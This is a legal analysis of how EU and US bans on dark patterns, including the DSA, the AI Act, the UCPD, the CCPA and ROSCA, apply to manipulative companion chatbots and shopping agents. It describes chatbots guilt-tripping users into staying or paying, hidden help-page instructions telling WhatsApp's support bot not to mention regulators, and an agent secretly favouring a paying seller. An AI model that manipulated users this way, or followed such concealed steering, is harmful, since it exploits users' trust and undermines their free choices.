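# Applying dark-pattern bans to manipulative AI chatbots and agents

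## What the bans on deceptive design prohibit

A dark pattern, which some regulators prefer to call "deceptive design", is an interface design that deceives users or impairs their ability to choose freely. For example, a subscription service may let people sign up with one click on a button that fills the screen, but place the cancel button several menus deep, behind a page of discount offers. A companion chatbot, which a company designs to act as a friend, partner or confidant over many conversations, may answer a user's goodbye with a plea to stay or a hint that it will be lonely. Unlike the subscriber, the user can see how to leave, but the reply pressures them not to.

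Several laws in the European Union and the United States prohibit the subscription trick. Whether they also prohibit the plea depends on each law's wording, which varies a good deal.

### From design slang to statute

Harry Brignull, a British interface designer, coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010. Ruohonen, Koskinen and colleagues (2025), in *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research*, trace its earliest use to warnings about online marketplaces that tricked people into buying things they did not want. Brignull also named individual patterns, such as the "roach motel", a subscription that is hard to cancel. The name comes from an American insect trap that is easy to enter and impossible to leave. Lechevalier (2024), in *Towards an Empowerment-Based Regulation of Dark Patterns*, describes the pattern's typical form as a free trial that conceals a paid subscription,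 which renews automatically and is hard to cancel. A behavioural study for the European Commission found in 2022 that 97% of the most popular websites and apps among EU consumers used at least one dark pattern.

The term "dark pattern" entered statute in California in November 2020, when voters approved the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA), which amended the state's consumer privacy law, the CCPA. The EU followed in 2022 with the Digital Services Act (DSA). Its AI Act of 2024 prohibits related conduct, but the prohibition itself does not use the term. Older consumer laws in the US and Europe already prohibited many of the same practices under other names, and the newer European rules are hard to understand without the older law.

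### The EU's general backstop

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD) binds every trader who deals with consumers, online or in a shop. Authorities fall back on it when no more specific rule applies. Its annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end. Articles 6 to 9 prohibit misleading practices and aggressive ones, which involve harassment, coercion or "undue influence". A general clause, Article 5(2), covers any other practice that falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour.

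For a practice not listed in the annex, an authority must show that it is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. The authority does not have to prove financial loss or intent. The term covers choices about whether to buy, pay for or keep a product, and whether to exercise a contractual right. The EU's Court of Justice has held that it also includes the decision to enter a shop. If a practice foreseeably affects a group that is vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, the test uses the average member of that group instead.

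The buried cancel button fits this scheme easily, because Article 9 lists "onerous or disproportionate non-contractual barriers" to ending a contract among the signs of an aggressive practice.

National authorities enforce the UCPD, and fines differ by country. When authorities in several member states act together against a widespread infringement, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's annual turnover in those states. The Digital Fairness Act, a further EU measure aimed at dark patterns and addictive design, is not yet law.

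### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) contains the EU's best-known ban on dark patterns, but Article 25(1) binds only providers of online platforms. An online platform, such as a social network or a marketplace, stores information at its users' request and makes it available to a potentially unlimited number of people. The ban therefore doesn't cover email or private messaging. It also doesn't cover a service whose public side is a minor and purely ancillary feature, and the Act gives the comments section of an online newspaper as an example. Micro and small enterprises are generally exempt. A supermarket that sells its own goods on its own website is not a platform, so the ban doesn't apply to its checkout, even if the design is manipulative.

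Those who are bound may not "design, organise or operate" their interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users, or that otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make "free and informed decisions". The Act defines none of these verbs. Most of the concrete content comes from recital 67, part of the explanatory preamble, which guides interpretation but does not bind. There the European Parliament and Council listed examples:

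- giving one option more visual prominence than another;
- asking again for a choice that the user has already made;
- making cancellation much more cumbersome than sign-up;
- choosing default settings that are very difficult to change.

The recital covers distortion "either on purpose or in effect", so intent is not required. Article 25 requires no proof of harm beyond the impaired decision. It protects all users of the platform, including businesses. Legitimate advertising that complies with EU law is not in itself a dark pattern, and platforms can still offer their users new services.

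Article 25(2) then narrows the prohibition considerably by excluding practices "covered by" the UCPD or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Lawyers disagree about what "covered" means. On a wide reading, the UCPD covers every commercial practice aimed at consumers, fair or unfair, so Article 25 protects only people who are not consumers, such as businesses that sell through a marketplace. On a narrow reading, the UCPD covers only the practices it prohibits, so Article 25 can still apply to a manipulative design that passes the UCPD's tests.

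The narrow reading better fits the DSA's stated aim of protecting consumers, but it may not help them much, because it is hard to find a design that complies with the UCPD but breaches Article 25. The Commission has not settled the question. When it fined the social network X €120 million in December 2025, partly because the paid blue checkmark falsely suggested a verified identity, it applied Article 25 without discussing the overlap. On the wide reading, a platform's buried cancel button may therefore fall under the UCPD alone, even though it is a textbook case in recital 67.

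Who enforces the rules depends on the platform's size. The Commission has priority in cases against very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. If it opens no case, the national coordinator in the provider's home country may act, according to Knoke, Riede and colleagues in *DSA decoded #1*. National coordinators also supervise smaller platforms. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. For the largest platforms, Article 74 sets this limit, and the Commission may fine only intentional or negligent breaches. Prighter's *Implementation, cooperation, penalties and enforcement* reproduces the article.

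### Article 5 of the AI Act

The AI Act's bans apply to AI systems in any kind of service. They cover anyone who places a system on the EU market, puts it into service there or uses it professionally. A company outside the EU is also bound if people in the EU use the system's output. Open-source systems are not exempt from Article 5, but purely personal use is. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the July 2026 reform added two prohibitions on sexual imagery. The reform did not change points (a) and (b), which have been in force since 2 February 2025.

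Point (a) concerns manipulation. A breach needs all of the following:

1. The system deploys subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The objective or the effect is to distort a person's or a group's behaviour materially.
3. The distortion works by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
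5. The result is "significant harm", actual or reasonably likely, to them or to someone else.

Point (b) covers systems that exploit a weakness stemming from a person's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation". The system must again have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. But an authority has less to prove, because it need not show that the system used any deceptive technique or impaired an informed decision.

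Point (a) is unclear about whether the ban requires intent. "Purposefully" suggests that somebody must have meant to manipulate, but "the objective, or the effect" suggests that intent is unnecessary. The drafting history favours the second reading. The Commission's original 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques that a system used "in order to" distort behaviour. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the Washington think tank Future of Privacy Forum, recounts how European Parliament amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and concludes that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. But the final text still contains "purposefully", and a defendant will point to it. The Commission published guidelines on Article 5 in February 2025, but *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that they are non-binding and that each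 case needs its own assessment.

Unlike the consumer rules, Article 5 of the AI Act requires significant harm. Paying for an unwanted month of a subscription is a distorted transactional decision under the UCPD, but probably not significant harm. *Recital 29* narrows the ban further by providing that common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law, for example in advertising, do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. However, the AI Act leaves consumer law untouched and has no equivalent of Article 25(2) of the DSA, so an authority can apply both Article 5 and the UCPD to the same conduct.

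National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 5, with one large exception. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, now has exclusive charge of systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI systems inside very large platforms and search engines. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the change to 2 August 2026. Breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the legal guide *Prohibited AI Practices*. The AI Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that ignores its orders.

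### California's privacy rules

California's definition of a dark pattern is the most explicit but has the narrowest scope. Section 1798.140(l) of the Civil Code defines a dark pattern as a user interface with the "substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". The definition applies only where the CCPA gives consumers a privacy choice, such as consenting to the use of their data or opting out of its sale. The law covers for-profit businesses that operate in California and exceed certain revenue or data-volume thresholds.

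The statute's main sanction is that "agreement obtained through use of dark patterns does not constitute consent", so a company that relied on such an agreement never had permission to process the data. Section 7004 of the accompanying regulation also requires "symmetry in choice", which means that the path to the more private option may not be longer, harder or slower than the path to the less private one. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Avoiding Dark Patterns* (2024) lists a banner with "Accept All" and "Decline All" as symmetrical, and a request to sell personal data that offers "yes" and "ask me later" as asymmetrical. The amended regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026 keep the symmetry principle.

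The California Privacy Protection Agency says dark patterns are "about effect, not intent". No one has to prove harm, either. The agency and the state's attorney general can each seek up to $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if the violation was intentional or involved the data of a child under 16. Multiplied by the number of users, these penalties can be large. The CCPA does not cover a hidden cancel button unless the button is how users refuse the use of their data.

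### US federal law

Congress has never passed a general ban on dark patterns, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which has prohibited "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce since 1938. Section 5 binds most businesses, but banks, some common carriers and most non-profits fall outside the FTC's jurisdiction.

Deception and unfairness are separate grounds, each with its own test. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Neither test requires intent. The unfairness test explicitly requires weighing injury against benefits, which none of the European bans does, and it puts a significant burden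 of proof on the FTC.

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA) sets more specific rules for subscriptions. It covers online "negative option" sales, in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to further charges. The seller must disclose all material terms clearly before taking billing details, obtain express informed consent before charging, and provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping the charges. A cancel button that customers cannot find violates the last requirement, even without proof of deception or injury. The FTC had written a more detailed "click-to-cancel" rule, but a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025.

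The two statutes differ most in their penalties. A first breach of Section 5 carries no civil fine. The FTC can order the company to stop, and the company faces penalties if it disobeys. Under ROSCA, even a first breach exposes the seller to civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, at the rate set in January 2025, if the seller knew or should have known that the conduct was unlawful. State attorneys general can also sue under ROSCA.

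Lechevalier judges the European framework relatively precise and American lawmakers more restrained. This describes how much each side has legislated better than it describes the drafting. A seller can learn what ROSCA requires from a single sentence, while a platform must look to the recitals to learn what "manipulates" means in the DSA.

Almost none of these laws require intent for a breach, but a company that didn't mean to manipulate anyone will often pay a smaller penalty. The Commission can fine a very large platform only if the platform acted intentionally or negligently, California triples its maximum penalty for intentional violations, and the FTC must show actual or implied knowledge to collect penalties under ROSCA.

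| Law | Who is bound | Prohibited conduct | Intent or effect | Harm to be shown | Main exclusions | Enforcer and maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCPD | Traders dealing with consumers | Misleading, aggressive or otherwise unfair practices | Effect, actual or likely | Distorted transactional decision (none for listed practices) | Dealings between businesses | National authorities; at least 4% of turnover in the states concerned, for joint cases |
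| DSA, Article 25 | Online platforms, except most small firms | Interfaces that deceive, manipulate or impair free choice | Either | None beyond the impaired decision | Practices "covered by" the UCPD or GDPR | Commission or national coordinators; 6% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Providers and professional users of AI systems | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Either, though "purposefully" is disputed | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Personal use; lawful, common commercial practices | AI Office or national authorities; €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
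| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | As for (a) | Exploiting age, disability or social or economic situation | Either | As for (a) | As for (a) | As for (a) |
| CCPA | Larger businesses handling Californians' data | Interfaces that subvert privacy choices | Effect | None | Choices unrelated to personal data | State privacy agency or attorney general; $2,663 or $7,988 per violation |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Most businesses | Deceptive or unfair practices | Effect, actual or likely | Deception: a material point. Unfairness: substantial injury | Banks, some carriers, most non-profits | FTC; no civil fine for a first breach |
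| ROSCA | Online sellers using negative options | Hidden terms, charges without consent, no simple way to stop them | Neither; breach of a duty is enough | None | Sales without a negative option | FTC or state attorneys general; $53,088 per violation |

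## The view that existing bans already reach manipulative chatbots

Section 5 of the FTC Act and the UCPD prohibit practices, and the AI Act prohibits techniques. None of these bans mentions buttons or menus. The DSA and California's privacy law do refer to interfaces, but a chatbot's interface consists mostly of its replies. Users cancel or refuse by typing, and the reply can be an obstacle. A chatbot that answers "cancel" with three messages urging the user to stay obstructs them in much the same way as a website that puts three pages of offers before the cancel button. Most of the legal tests depend on the effect on the user's choice, so it should not matter whether a designer or a language model created the obstacle.

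Michael Atleson, an attorney at the FTC, warned in *The Luring Test*, a 2023 post on the agency's website, that manipulation through generative AI can be deceptive or unfair when it leads people to act against their own goals. He pointed to the FTC's earlier cases about in-game purchases and obstructed cancellations, though a staff post does not bind the agency. The European Commission takes a similar view in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). It treats the dark patterns that Article 25 of the DSA prohibits as examples of manipulative or deceptive techniques under the AI Act, if they are likely to cause significant harm. It adds that the AI Act also covers chatbots from companies that the DSA does not regulate.

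### How the Commission reads Article 5 of the AI Act

The AI Act does not define "purposefully manipulative" techniques. The European Commission takes the phrase to mean techniques that are designed to, or "objectively aim" to, steer people in a way that undermines their autonomy. The word "objectively" lets an authority judge a technique by how it works on people rather than by what the company intended. One of the Commission's examples is a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to a person's data or exploits their individual vulnerabilities. A companion chatbot that has stored months of a user's private disclosures is well placed to do this.

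When a language model manipulates users, often nobody designed it to. Its training text may contain a lot of manipulative talk, or its developer may reward replies that human raters like, which may reinforce flattery or guilt-tripping. The Commission considers such a system covered even if no human intended the result, so a company cannot defend itself by showing that no employee wrote a guilt-tripping message.

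However, the Commission makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. It does not explain how to tell incidental behaviour from learned behaviour, which is hard to do for a language model because nearly everything it does is learned. The outcome will probably depend on the precautions. A company that tested its chatbot for guilt-tripping and trained most of it away has a decent defence if a few such replies still occur, and a much stronger one than a company that found the pattern in its logs, noticed that it kept people subscribed and left it alone.

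"Deceptive" techniques present false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour. The European Commission's example is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to run a scam. Ordinary factual errors may fall outside the ban if the provider has warned users about them, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health. Labelling a chatbot as AI reduces the risk of deception, but the Commission accepts that a technique can still distort behaviour despite the label. This matters for companion chatbots, whose users become attached even though they generally know that they are talking to software.

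"Material distortion" means a substantial effect on behaviour. The Commission borrows from the UCPD, so an authority need only show that the technique can have this effect. The authority normally considers how an average member of the affected group would react, but where the manipulation is personalised, it may instead examine what the system did to a particular person. Article 5 would otherwise be awkward to apply to chatbots, because no two users see the same conversation.

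In the Commission's most detailed chatbot example, a provider builds a well-being assistant to encourage healthy habits. The assistant exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them into extreme exercise without rest or water, and a user has a heart attack. The Commission would apply the ban even though the provider did not intend any of this, because it failed to take suitable precautions.

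### Whether the harm threshold is too high

Critics can fairly object that a ban limited to "significant harm" will miss nearly all manipulation by chatbots. A heart attack would clearly qualify, but most manipulation probably makes the user lose an hour of sleep or pay for another month.

The European Commission gives two examples of companion chatbots. In the first, an app uses human-like features and emotional cues to make users dependent on it, which could have consequences as serious as suicidal behaviour. The Commission says this app can meet the threshold for the ban. In the second, a human-like design makes the companion more engaging, but the app does not manipulate users in a way that is likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency, so the Commission places it outside the ban. Many real products will fall between these two examples.

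The test is less demanding than it first appears. The harm need only be reasonably likely, and it can be psychological. The Commission recognises that psychological harm may build up slowly and go unnoticed at first. Authorities should also consider how long the harm lasts, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the affected people are. The threshold is lower for children. Point (b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable groups, and the Commission's examples include a system that fosters unhealthy attachment in children by simulating emotions. Point (b) is less useful for protecting lonely adults, because the Commission does not regard loneliness as a "specific social or economic situation", so an authority would have to use point (a) for them.

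The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant to whether harm is significant, but it also requires the effect on individuals to be "material and significant in each case". An authority therefore probably can't add up a million unwanted €10 charges and call the total significant harm. The Commission also wants Article 5 read narrowly, because breaches carry the AI Act's highest fines.

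A better answer to the objection is that Article 5 does not have to catch everything. Other EU law still applies to manipulation below its threshold, and the Commission states that the UCPD covers misleading and aggressive practices when they are "AI-driven". The UCPD requires a likely effect on a transactional decision rather than significant harm, and the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive counts continuing to use a service, for instance by scrolling through a feed, as such a decision. On that reading, the UCPD can reach a chatbot that pressures a user to keep talking, even if the user pays nothing. Neither this guidance nor the guidelines on Article 5 are binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree with either.

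### Privacy choices made in conversation

California's rules apply to chatbots more easily, though they cover less. In its 2024 advisory, the California Privacy Protection Agency suggests that businesses ask whether the consumer's path to saying "no" is longer than the path to saying "yes". For a chatbot, one can count the messages each path takes. The agency also reminds businesses that they must check interfaces they deploy through service providers, so a company that licenses its chatbot from a vendor still has to check how the chatbot handles privacy choices.

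The advisory's slogan that dark patterns are about effect and not intent slightly simplifies the regulation. Section 7004 makes intent a factor, but not the deciding one. An interface may still be a dark pattern if the business did not mean it to impair choice but knows that it does and fails to fix it. This fits the case of a chatbot that learned manipulative behavior in training.

The agency has already fined a company over asymmetric choices. In March 2025 the carmaker Honda agreed to pay $632,500, partly because its website required two steps to refuse advertising cookies and only one to accept them. The fine also covered other faults, such as demanding too much personal information from people who wanted to opt out.

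A discovery in October 2026 shows how a similar problem could arise in a chatbot. WIRED reported on 19 October that WhatsApp's help pages had contained hidden instructions for its AI support chatbot. Redact, a company that sells tools for deleting social media content, found the instructions. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, by Redact's founder (Saltman, 2026), describes how the company read all 545 pages linked from the help centre. *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 80 of those pages contained hidden text.

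*WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that most of the 102 instructions to the chatbot were harmless, and many referred users to other support channels. But the page on deleting an account contained the line "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." Another page had an instruction not to cite the GDPR once a user had mentioned a lawyer. WhatsApp itself tells users in its European privacy policy that they may complain to a regulator. WhatsApp told WIRED that it had fixed a bug that made the instructions appear in the pages, which explains why outsiders could read them but not why WhatsApp wrote them.

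The instructions refer to European authorities and law, but a business covered by the CCPA could handle deletion requests and opt-outs through a similar chatbot. The conversation would then be a method for submitting privacy requests, and the symmetry rule would apply to it. A chatbot that records consent after a single "yes", but makes users explain over five messages why they want their data deleted, would very likely break the rule.

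The chatbot's silence about the regulator is a harder case. A user whose request has failed may never learn that they can go to the regulator, but the silence doesn't make any path longer or remove an option. The agency would have to show that the silence substantially impairs the user's choice. It would also need evidence from actual conversations, because the hidden text shows only what WhatsApp instructed the chatbot to do.

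The CCPA's ban covers only privacy choices, so it does not apply when a companion chatbot begs a user to stay up talking or to buy it a virtual gift.

### The FTC's cases and inquiries

The leading American precedent on dark patterns is the FTC's case against Amazon. The FTC sued in June 2023, alleging that Amazon had enrolled millions of people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. According to the complaint, cancelling took four pages and six clicks. Amazon settled in September 2025, a few days into the trial. The FTC announced that Amazon had agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and refund $1.5 billion to an estimated 35 million customers. The settlement also requires Amazon to make cancelling easy and available through the same method as sign-up.

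The settlement bars Amazon from using a decline button that reads "No, I don't want Free Shipping," a term especially useful to those who want to apply the law to chatbots. The wording made customers describe their refusal as a foolish choice. The settlement also requires the decline button to be clear and conspicuous, but the ban on that sentence applies however prominent the button is. If one loaded sentence on a button can be a dark pattern, it is hard to see why the same sentence in a chat window could not be.

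The case is a weaker legal precedent than the sum suggests, though. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) notes that Amazon and its executives admitted no guilt. The court did rule against Amazon on 17 September, before the trial, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). But JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B* (2025) describes that ruling as a finding that Amazon had violated at least one aspect of ROSCA. The ruling concerned Amazon taking billing details before disclosing the terms. No judge decided whether the cancellation process or the button's wording was unlawful.

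The money also depended on ROSCA. In its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) to the Senate, the FTC said that since a Supreme Court ruling it can no longer use its main court procedure to win refunds for violations of Section 5, and it asked Congress to restore that power. The FTC therefore has much less to threaten a company with when a chatbot's manipulation has nothing to do with a subscription.

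In January 2025, three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the FTC to investigate Luka's companion chatbot, Replika. Their complaint is 67 pages long, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026). The groups accused Luka of deceptive advertising and of designing its chatbots to make users emotionally dependent. The advertising allegation is conventional, but the dependence allegation would require the FTC to treat a style of conversation as an unfair or deceptive practice. Anyone can file such a complaint, and the FTC has no duty to act on it.

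In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how the companies make money from user engagement, how they design and approve characters, and how they test for harm to children and teenagers. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, so they are not allegations that any company broke the law. But they suggest that the agency regards engagement as a consumer protection matter.

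More recently, in July 2026, the FTC proposed a broader policy statement on the "steering" of AI outputs. Under it, developers would probably be deceiving consumers if they steered a model's answers towards goals that users do not expect, unless they clearly disclosed it. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the immediate targets were companies that alter outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states. In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller objects that the proposal identifies no deceived consumers and that the Constitution protects such steering as editing. But if the FTC's theory holds, it would also apply to a companion chatbot that a company has secretly tuned to keep subscribers from leaving.

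On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies under the FTC Act. News reports did not specify the conduct under investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). In October the FTC followed with subpoenas about safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Neither account indicates that the FTC is looking at emotional manipulation.

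### Whether an authority has punished a chatbot's manipulation

Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million for data protection violations, in a decision announced in May 2025. It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy notice and had no effective way of checking users' ages. People sometimes cite the fine as a penalty for Replika's emotional manipulation, but none of these findings depended on whether the chatbot manipulated anyone.

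American states have come closer with Character.AI, a service on which users talk to AI characters. Several began investigating after a 2024 lawsuit alleged that its chatbots had drawn a child into an exploitative relationship and contributed to his suicide. The investigation "identified potential consumer protection and privacy violations", according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), though a potential violation is not a finding. By then the company was bankrupt, and 40 attorneys general were asking the bankruptcy court to protect its users in any sale. Mills also counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion services, but private settlements do not establish what a dark-pattern ban covers.

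None of these cases is a clear example of an authority using a dark-pattern ban to punish manipulation in a chatbot's conversations. The closest older parallel may be the FTC's 2016 settlement with the operators of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. The FTC alleged that fake female profiles had lured men into buying memberships. The case shows that fake companionship can be a deceptive sales practice, but those men thought they were dealing with real women, whereas Replika's users know they are talking to a chatbot.

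### A worked example: guilt and a discount

Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for a companion chatbot and tells it they want to cancel. The chatbot replies that it will be heartbroken without them and offers three months at half price.

Under the AI Act, the plea may well be a manipulative technique, since it exploits the user's attachment. The discount on its own is a common commercial practice. The claim would probably fail on harm, because the user would likely just pay a reduced price for a few more months. The outcome could change if the user were severely dependent on the chatbot, had started to withdraw from other people, or were spending money they could not afford to lose. If the user were a child, an authority could turn to point (b). In the ordinary case, a European authority would do better to argue under the UCPD that the plea is undue influence on the user's decision to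 keep paying.

Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the FTC could call a chatbot's claim to be "heartbroken" a false statement that matters to the user's choice. The company would reply that no reasonable adult believes software has feelings. This defence is weaker if the company markets the chatbot to teenagers or isolated people, because the FTC then asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message.

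The FTC can also bring unfairness claims. Under its 1980 policy statement, a small harm to many people can be a substantial injury, which is a broader standard than the European Commission's reading of the AI Act. But emotional distress alone does not ordinarily count, and a user who can repeat the request could reasonably have avoided the charge.

**ROSCA** requires a simple way to stop recurring charges, so the legal risk depends mostly on what the chatbot does next. If it cancels as soon as the user says "no, cancel", one plea and one offer are probably lawful. In a 2021 policy statement, the FTC warned sellers not to unreasonably delay cancellation by trying to save the subscription. A chatbot that keeps pleading, changes the subject or responds as if it didn't understand creates that kind of delay, and if there is no other easy way to cancel, the company risks civil penalties. If the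 app also has a working, easy-to-find cancel button, the FTC's case is much weaker, even if the chatbot's reply is just as manipulative.

**California's privacy rules** do not apply to the request as it stands, because cancelling a subscription is not a privacy choice. They would apply if the subscriber also asked the company to delete their conversations and the chatbot tried to make them feel guilty for asking. If the chatbot offered the discount in exchange for permission to sell the subscriber's data, an agreement obtained through the plea might not count as consent.

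## The view that the bans leave gaps and new rules are needed

Suppose a free companion chatbot makes a lonely adult, who was about to log off, feel guilty for leaving, and the person stays for another hour. California's privacy rules and ROSCA don't cover this, and the harm is probably too slight for the AI Act. In Europe that leaves the UCPD and the DSA, and the argument for new rules is that both are weaker in this case than they seem.

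The European Commission partly agrees. The explanatory memorandum to its proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the UCPD, describes the directive as designed for a market that existed before the attention economy and personalisation. It also cites a 2024 review that found EU consumer law still relevant and necessary, but with gaps and legal uncertainties.

### Whether a private chat makes a service an online platform

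Article 25 of the DSA binds only online platforms, which store information at users' request and disseminate it to the public. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, apply both parts of this definition to ChatGPT. They consider the storage requirement met because ChatGPT keeps users' prompts so that they can return to a conversation, and users implicitly request this storage by using the service. Philipp Hacker and colleagues had argued in 2023 that such services don't host users' information, since the model produces the text. Lorente and Gardhouse accept this for the replies but not for the prompts.

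Ordinary conversations fail the second part of the definition because nobody else can read a private chat. Users can share a conversation through a link, but Lorente and Gardhouse think this falls short because ChatGPT has no public feed or directory of shared chats. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that paying users build with their own instructions and can publish for any registered user to find. Lorente and Gardhouse think most of these do meet the definition, so they classify ChatGPT as a hybrid, a search engine with some features of a platform.

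The same reasoning would probably make Character.AI a platform, because its users publish characters for others to talk to. Replika would not be one, because it gives each user a private companion. Article 25 would then apply to a guilt-tripping message from Character.AI but not to the same message from Replika. The argument is uncertain even for ChatGPT, since OpenAI could describe custom GPTs as a minor and ancillary feature, which the DSA disregards.

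On 31 August 2026, the European Commission addressed only the search half of ChatGPT's hybrid service. Its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* names ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox very large online platforms. ChatGPT's search feature clearly met the threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU, having reached 120.4 million by late 2025. The legal question was whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links is a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had urged the Commission to decide that it is.

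Article 25 of the DSA applies only to online platforms, so ChatGPT's designation as a very large online search engine does not bring its conversations under the ban on dark patterns. OpenAI must instead assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious harm to users' mental well-being. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* gives January 2027 as the deadline for compliance. The DSA's preamble lists interface design that may stimulate behavioural addiction among the sources of such risks, so the Commission could press OpenAI about manipulative replies. But a duty to manage risks is weaker than a ban, because one manipulative conversation would not in itself put OpenAI in breach.

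The duties may not cover the conversations that matter most. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries, and someone confiding in it probably isn't asking for web results. Lorente and Gardhouse would still count every user, because ChatGPT automatically determines when to search. The Commission has yet to show how far its supervision will extend.

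### What the carve-out leaves for Article 25

Even if a chatbot counts as a platform, Article 25(2) excludes practices "covered by" the UCPD from the ban. The wide reading treats every commercial practice aimed at consumers as covered, so it exempts a chatbot's attempts to keep a customer. Supporters of the narrow reading, which excludes only unfair practices, reply that the UCPD applies, in its own words, to "unfair" commercial practices. They add that the wide reading would protect businesses selling on a marketplace better than the consumers who shop there.

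A free companion chatbot's plea to keep talking may be a rare example of a practice that the UCPD allows and Article 25 forbids. The Commission regards continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. If the EU's Court of Justice accepted that view, the UCPD could protect an adult who stays up for another hour because of the plea. If the court rejected it, the plea could pass the UCPD's tests. Article 25 could then protect the adult, but only if the chatbot is a platform.

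In a 2025 report on how the DSA fits with other EU law, the Commission conceded that the UCPD's general principles are hard to apply to dark patterns that change dynamically. It suggested that the broad wording of the DSA's Article 25 could cover them, but that is hard to reconcile with the carve-out in Article 25(2). Some scholars want to delete the carve-out so that authorities could apply both the DSA and the UCPD to the same conduct, as they already can with the AI Act and the UCPD.

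The only precedent is the Commission's December 2025 decision on X's blue checkmark, its first finding of non-compliance under the DSA. The Commission found that selling the checkmark without verifying buyers' identities deceived users and exposed them to impersonation. X objected that the law was unclear, and the decision did little to clarify it.

The decision shows that the Commission will enforce Article 25 against a false signal, but it is less helpful against a chatbot. The checkmark looked the same to everyone, so an official could open the website and see it. A chatbot may plead with one user to stay and let the next leave without comment, so the Commission would need records of many conversations to show a pattern.

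### Agents that steer users, and websites that steer agents

An AI agent carries out tasks such as shopping with little instruction, so it can manipulate its user without saying anything persuasive. Suppose a user asks an agent for the cheapest suitable kettle, and it buys a more expensive one because the seller pays the agent's provider a commission. The UCPD applies because the user is a consumer and the provider is a trader, and hiding the commission could well be a misleading omission. The directive's annex also prohibits undisclosed paid placement in search results, but if the agent buys without showing results, the user has no list in which to spot a paid entry.

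In other cases, the agent acts in the user's interest but the website uses a dark pattern. A travel site may add insurance to the basket by default, and the user pays for it if the agent fails to remove it. It is unclear whom the site has deceived, because the UCPD test depends on how a practice affects the average consumer, and only the agent, which is not a consumer, saw the page.

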